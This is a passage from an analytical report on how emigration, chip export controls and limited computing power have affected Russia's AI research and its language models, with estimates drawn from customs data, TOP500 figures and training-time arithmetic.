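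A headcount of returns also doesn't measure skills. Balabanova and Lazenkova (2026) write in *Внешняя миграция российских IT-специалистов* that many of those who left for good were highly qualified, with strong outflows among senior and mid-level developers. If so, Russia could recover most of the people it lost and still be short of experienced staff.

### AI researchers

There seems to be no published count of AI researchers who have left Russia. Stanford HAI's figures exclude Russia, and HSE University's study of A* conferences counts papers rather than people. Individual cases, such as machine-learning researcher Mikhail Burtsev's departure in September 2022, cannot show how common such moves were. The closest evidence is Lovakov's finding that computer science was among the worst-hit fields, but most computer scientists do not work on AI.

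Emigration alone probably does not explain the fall in Russia's share of AI papers. In 2023, Russia published about 21% fewer AI papers in Scopus than it needed to keep its 2021 share. At Lovakov's average rate, it lost about 1.6% of its researchers in 2022 and 2023 combined. Even if AI researchers left at three times that rate, they would have had to publish more than four times as much as the average researcher to account for the whole gap.

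Russia's research output may fall by more than the number of departures suggests, because mobile researchers tend to be unusually productive. In Subbotin and Aref's data, the 5.2% of authors who moved between countries contributed to 28% of the papers. But that share includes papers they wrote outside Russia, and many of the less mobile authors wrote only one paper, so it overstates how much Russia loses when an active researcher leaves.

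## Sanctions on chips and the computing power Russia has

AI needs compute, the processing capacity used to train and run models. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), specialised chips that the American company Nvidia designs and TSMC manufactures in Taiwan. Russia makes no advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026), a Reuters report, so it has to import them.

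### What Russia lost in 2022

On the day Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States began requiring a licence to sell Russia almost any advanced chip or computer, and it refused most applications. The rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, which includes practically all advanced chips. The European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan adopted similar export controls.

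Many companies went further than the law required. Nvidia, Intel and AMD stopped selling to Russia within weeks, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google stopped taking new Russian cloud customers. By May 2023, half of all Russian companies had lost technical support and access to advanced technology, according to a policy brief from DGAP, a German foreign policy institute. The state-controlled bank Sberbank is one of Russia's main AI developers. Its chief executive, German Gref, called graphics cards the most difficult hardware to replace (Marrow, in *Russia's Sberbank CEO names graphics cards as trickiest hardware to replace*).

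TSMC also stopped making processors for the Russian design firms Baikal Electronics and MCST. The processors were general-purpose, so losing them did little direct harm to AI training, but Russia also lost the most obvious way to produce an AI chip of its own design.

### Buying through third countries

Resale is the main remaining route for American AI chips into Russia. The Finnish broadcaster Yle found in customs data that Russian companies have bought more than €100 million of Nvidia products since the invasion, most of them on US or EU sanctions lists (RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips*). Reuters' statement that sanctions "halted" imports of American AI chips is therefore too strong, but the trade is small. An H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023, costs very roughly €25,000 before any reseller's mark-up, so €100 million would buy about 4,000.

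Russian AI developers probably received fewer than that through the recorded trade, because the total includes cheaper products and not all Nvidia components go to AI developers. Ukrainian intelligence has found some in Russian drones and a missile, according to UNN's *российские компании приобрели компоненты Nvidia на сумму свыше €100 млн* (2026). But customs data omit smuggled goods and may not identify Nvidia chips inside another company's servers.

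More than 300 companies supplied the products, including firms in the United Arab Emirates, Thailand, Serbia and China. Most made only one shipment. The US or EU later sanctioned nearly 80 of the 300, but sanctioning a company after its only shipment does little to stop the trade. Prosecution may deter more people, and Finland has charged the head of one intermediary, Luminor.

CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026) cites figures from the Russian company Kodik showing that unofficial imports of GPU servers fell from thousands in 2024 to dozens in 2026. Delivery times rose from two months to six.

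Kodik's figure for 2024 is hard to reconcile with Yle's total. A thousand servers with eight H100s each would cost at least €200 million. Many of the servers probably had cheaper cards or were listed under other brands in customs records.

### Chinese chips and foreign data centres

Sberbank's chief executive, Herman Gref, said in May 2026 that he hoped to run the bank's language model, GigaChat, on Chinese chips (Reuters, 2026). The best candidate is Huawei's Ascend 950, which Reuters ranks below Nvidia's H200. Huawei aims to make 750,000 of one version in 2026, but Tom's Hardware reports that many of the chips are defective and that each takes about eight months to produce.

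Chinese internet companies are also competing for Huawei's chips. ByteDance alone ordered $5.6 billion worth, roughly 50 times the €100 million in Yle's customs data. Switching to Huawei also means adapting software written for Nvidia's chips. Gref's talks in China were inconclusive, a person with knowledge of them told Reuters. Sberbank already has some Chinese chips, though, since its infrastructure mixes Western and Chinese hardware, according to www1.ru's *Sber wants to buy Chinese processors for "GigaChat"* (2026).

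Renting computing power abroad would let Russian companies avoid importing hardware. A recent decree lets them use foreign data centres if the security services agree, and Kazakhstan's president has welcomed Sberbank and Yandex to his country's market. The Kazakh group Freedom Holding is ordering up to 300 servers with Nvidia's new B300 chips. But a Kazakh company that rented such servers to Sberbank, which is under US sanctions, would risk losing its own supply of chips, and Freedom's founder has cut his business links with Russia.

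Russian alternatives are much further off. In January 2026 Sberbank bought 41.9% of the chipmaker Element, which mainly serves defence and industry and does not make AI accelerators. In June Sberbank presented a prototype processor that calculates with light and performs more than a billion matrix multiplications per second (Xinhua's *Sberbank unveils Russia's first optical computing processor for AI* (2026)). That speed cannot be compared with a GPU's unless the size of the matrices is known.

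### How much compute Russia has

Russian companies keep information about their data centres confidential, so any total is a rough estimate. The best common measure is the TOP500, which ranks supercomputers by speed in petaflops (thousands of trillions of calculations per second). Russia had seven machines on the November 2021 list, the last before the invasion. Yandex owned the three fastest, which totalled 50.4 petaflops. Sberbank's Christofari Neo, which uses Nvidia's A100 chips, reached 11.95 petaflops (bne IntelliNews (2021)).

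| Machines | Country | Petaflops | List |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | China | 2,198 | mid-2026 |
| El Capitan | United States | 1,809 | mid-2026 |
| Frontier | United States | 1,353 | mid-2026 |
| Aurora | United States | 1,012 | mid-2026 |
| All seven Russian machines | Russia | 73.7 | November 2021 |

Reuters reports that the supercomputers Russia uses to train AI date from before the war, so the 2021 total is a reasonable estimate for 2026. By that estimate, El Capitan is about 25 times as fast as the seven Russian machines combined (1,809 / 73.7), and LineShine is about 30 times as fast. The three American machines together are 57 times as fast.

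These ratios are only a rough guide to AI capacity. The ranking measures speed in high-precision arithmetic, whereas AI training mostly uses faster, less precise arithmetic. It also includes only machines that their owners submit. Russia may have added capacity since 2021 without reporting it, but American and Chinese companies also leave out most of their largest AI clusters, so the real gap is probably wider than the table suggests.

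Counts of GPUs are harder to find. Sber's *Vacancies in AI*, an undated recruitment page that gives hiring figures for 2022, advertises a cluster of 1,900 GPUs. Sberbank has also reportedly obtained about 9,000 GPUs since the invasion, but the original source and date of that report are unclear. If they were all H100s, they would have cost about €225 million, more than twice the round total in Yle's data.

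The 300 servers Freedom Holding is ordering would normally hold eight B300 chips each, or 2,400 in all. A B300 is about seven times as fast as an A100 in the arithmetic used for training. The Kazakh cluster would therefore have around nine times the capacity of Sberbank's 1,900 GPUs, even if all of those were A100s (2,400 × 7 / 1,900).

In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit Russia's largest AI data centre, a senior Sberbank executive confirmed (News.gr, *Ουκρανικά drones έπληξαν το μεγαλύτερο κέντρο δεδομένων της Ρωσίας*, 2026). A new decree requires private data centres to reserve 10% of their capacity to keep the country's IT infrastructure running (Stan, *Ordinul dat de Putin după ce dronele ucrainene au început să lovească*, 2026).

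Russian companies used about six times as much cloud GPU capacity in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race* (2026). The most common card among the companies surveyed was Nvidia's A4000, a workstation card with 16 gigabytes of memory. It can run small models, but a model with hundreds of billions of parameters needs hundreds of gigabytes.

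### Which research needs large clusters

Training time is roughly the number of operations a model requires, divided by the product of the number of chips, the speed of each chip and the fraction of that speed achieved in practice. An A100 can perform 312 trillion operations per second at the precision used for training. At 40% of that speed, 1,900 A100s would perform about 2.4 × 10^17 operations per second.

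| Training run | 1,900 A100s | 9,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | 16 months | about 1 month |
| 10^26 operations | 13 years | 11 months |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations may pose systemic risks, and California's law on frontier models starts at 10^26. Sberbank would struggle to reach even the lower threshold with 1,900 A100s. It could reach both with 9,000 H100s in one cluster if it did not need the chips to serve customers, but the 9,000 figure has no source.

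Other kinds of AI research need far less computing power than building a leading model. A proof about an optimisation algorithm needs no GPUs, and researchers can often test the algorithm on a few. Adapting an existing open model to a new task may take one server. Theory and optimisation are Russia's strongest areas, so a chip shortage should reduce its paper count less than its chances of building a leading model.

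A shortage might also push researchers towards theory, but the published figures don't show whether this has happened. Russia had a strong mathematical tradition long before the sanctions, so its present strength in theory isn't evidence of a shift. A proper test would compare the share of compute-heavy papers before and after 2022, in Russia and in similar countries not under sanctions.

The paper counts are weak evidence about the effect of chips, partly because ISSEK's yearly series ends in 2023. In 2022 the A100s in Russian supercomputers were still close to the best available, and the gap widened only as other countries installed newer chips. The fall in Russian papers in first-quartile venues in 2023 could reflect a lack of compute, but trouble with journal fees or foreign travel would explain it just as well. An effect on publications is plausible, especially since 2024, but unproven.

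### Russia's language models

Sberbank launched GigaChat Ultra in March 2026 and presented new versions of GigaChat in November. An early version of Ultra, released in 2025, had 702 billion parameters, and Sberbank says it trained that model from scratch. Yandex built YandexGPT 5 Pro, also from 2025, more cheaply by starting from the weights of Qwen 2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

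Starting from an open model saves much of the most expensive stage of training, which reduces the effect of a chip shortage, but it leaves the developer dependent on what foreign companies choose to release. This dependence seems widespread. The state oil company Rosneft has said it is technically unfeasible to require that models be developed and trained only by domestic companies, using Russian data (Charter97's *Санкции оставили Россию без передовых чипов для развития ИИ* (2026)).

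According to the headline of Stan's article, Russia is nine months behind both the United States and China in AI. That seems optimistic given the gap in compute, though open models can help a country keep up without much compute of its own. A lag in months also doesn't measure how many people use the models. Kiselev (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment commentary *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, calls GigaChat and similar projects niche products for the domestic market, particularly the state sector.

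### Sanctions or older weaknesses

Kiselev, an economist, accepts that war, sanctions and emigration have widened Russia's technological gap, but traces it to weak property rights, courts that are not independent and a lack of political competition. Research spending as a share of Russia's GDP has barely changed since 2010. In 2020, before the full-scale invasion, Russia's stock market was worth 45% of GDP, compared with 80% in China and 195% in the United States. Kiselev also points to successful companies that Russian founders have built abroad, such as Nebius, a Dutch-based firm that sells computing power to Microsoft.

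This is a good explanation of why Russia has few large AI companies. It works less well for research, because Russia's output of AI papers grew more than sixfold between 2010 and 2018 under much the same institutions. China is evidence against Kiselev's broader claim that regimes run by a small circle of people are destined for technological stagnation. One party holds power there, and DeepSeek, which Kiselev cites as an example of AI success, was founded there.

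The evidence points more clearly to sanctions in the case of computing power. In November 2021, Russia's seven machines on the TOP500 list of supercomputers had about 2.4% of the list's total speed, more than double Russia's 1.05% share of AI papers that year. By mid-2026, the combined speed of those seven machines would have been only 1% of that of the list's five fastest computers, and a smaller share of the total for all 500.

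Lack of money probably explains less of that decline, at least at Sberbank, which paid 27 billion roubles for its stake in Element. That is about $340 million at the rate bne IntelliNews uses, well above the €100 million in Yle's data for the whole country. Without sanctions, Sberbank could have spent that money on GPUs. But Russia's AI software market was worth only $318 million in 2025, so few other Russian companies would have had a commercial reason to buy chips on an American or Chinese scale.

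### Putin's claim of a global advantage

On 19 November 2026, after meeting Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Vladimir Putin said that Russia had a global advantage in AI (RT's *Путин заявил о глобальном преимуществе России в сфере искусственного интеллекта* (2026)). He attributed this to energy, citing Russia's hydrocarbon reserves, hydropower and renewables, according to Sputnik's *普京：俄罗斯在人工智能领域具有全球优势* (2026), and its lead in nuclear technology, according to Lenta.ru's *Путин назвал преимущество России при развитии ИИ* (2026).

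A week later, Putin told a conference in Moscow that shortages of electricity, power grids and complex components were becoming bottlenecks in the technological race (Vesti's *Путин обозначил барьеры для развития ИИ* (2026)). The two statements are compatible if the second describes the world. A country with plenty of electricity has something to offer when it is scarce elsewhere, and Putin did present Russia as a good partner for countries that want to develop AI (Kommersant's *Путин назвал Россию хорошим партнером для желающих развивать ИИ стран* (2026)).

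Electricity is useful for AI only if there are chips to use it. Even 9,000 H100s would draw about 6 megawatts, or perhaps 12 with their servers and cooling, while Russia's power stations can generate roughly 250,000 megawatts. Foreign companies could in principle bring their own chips to Russia to use the spare power, but American export controls forbid them to bring Nvidia chips without a licence.
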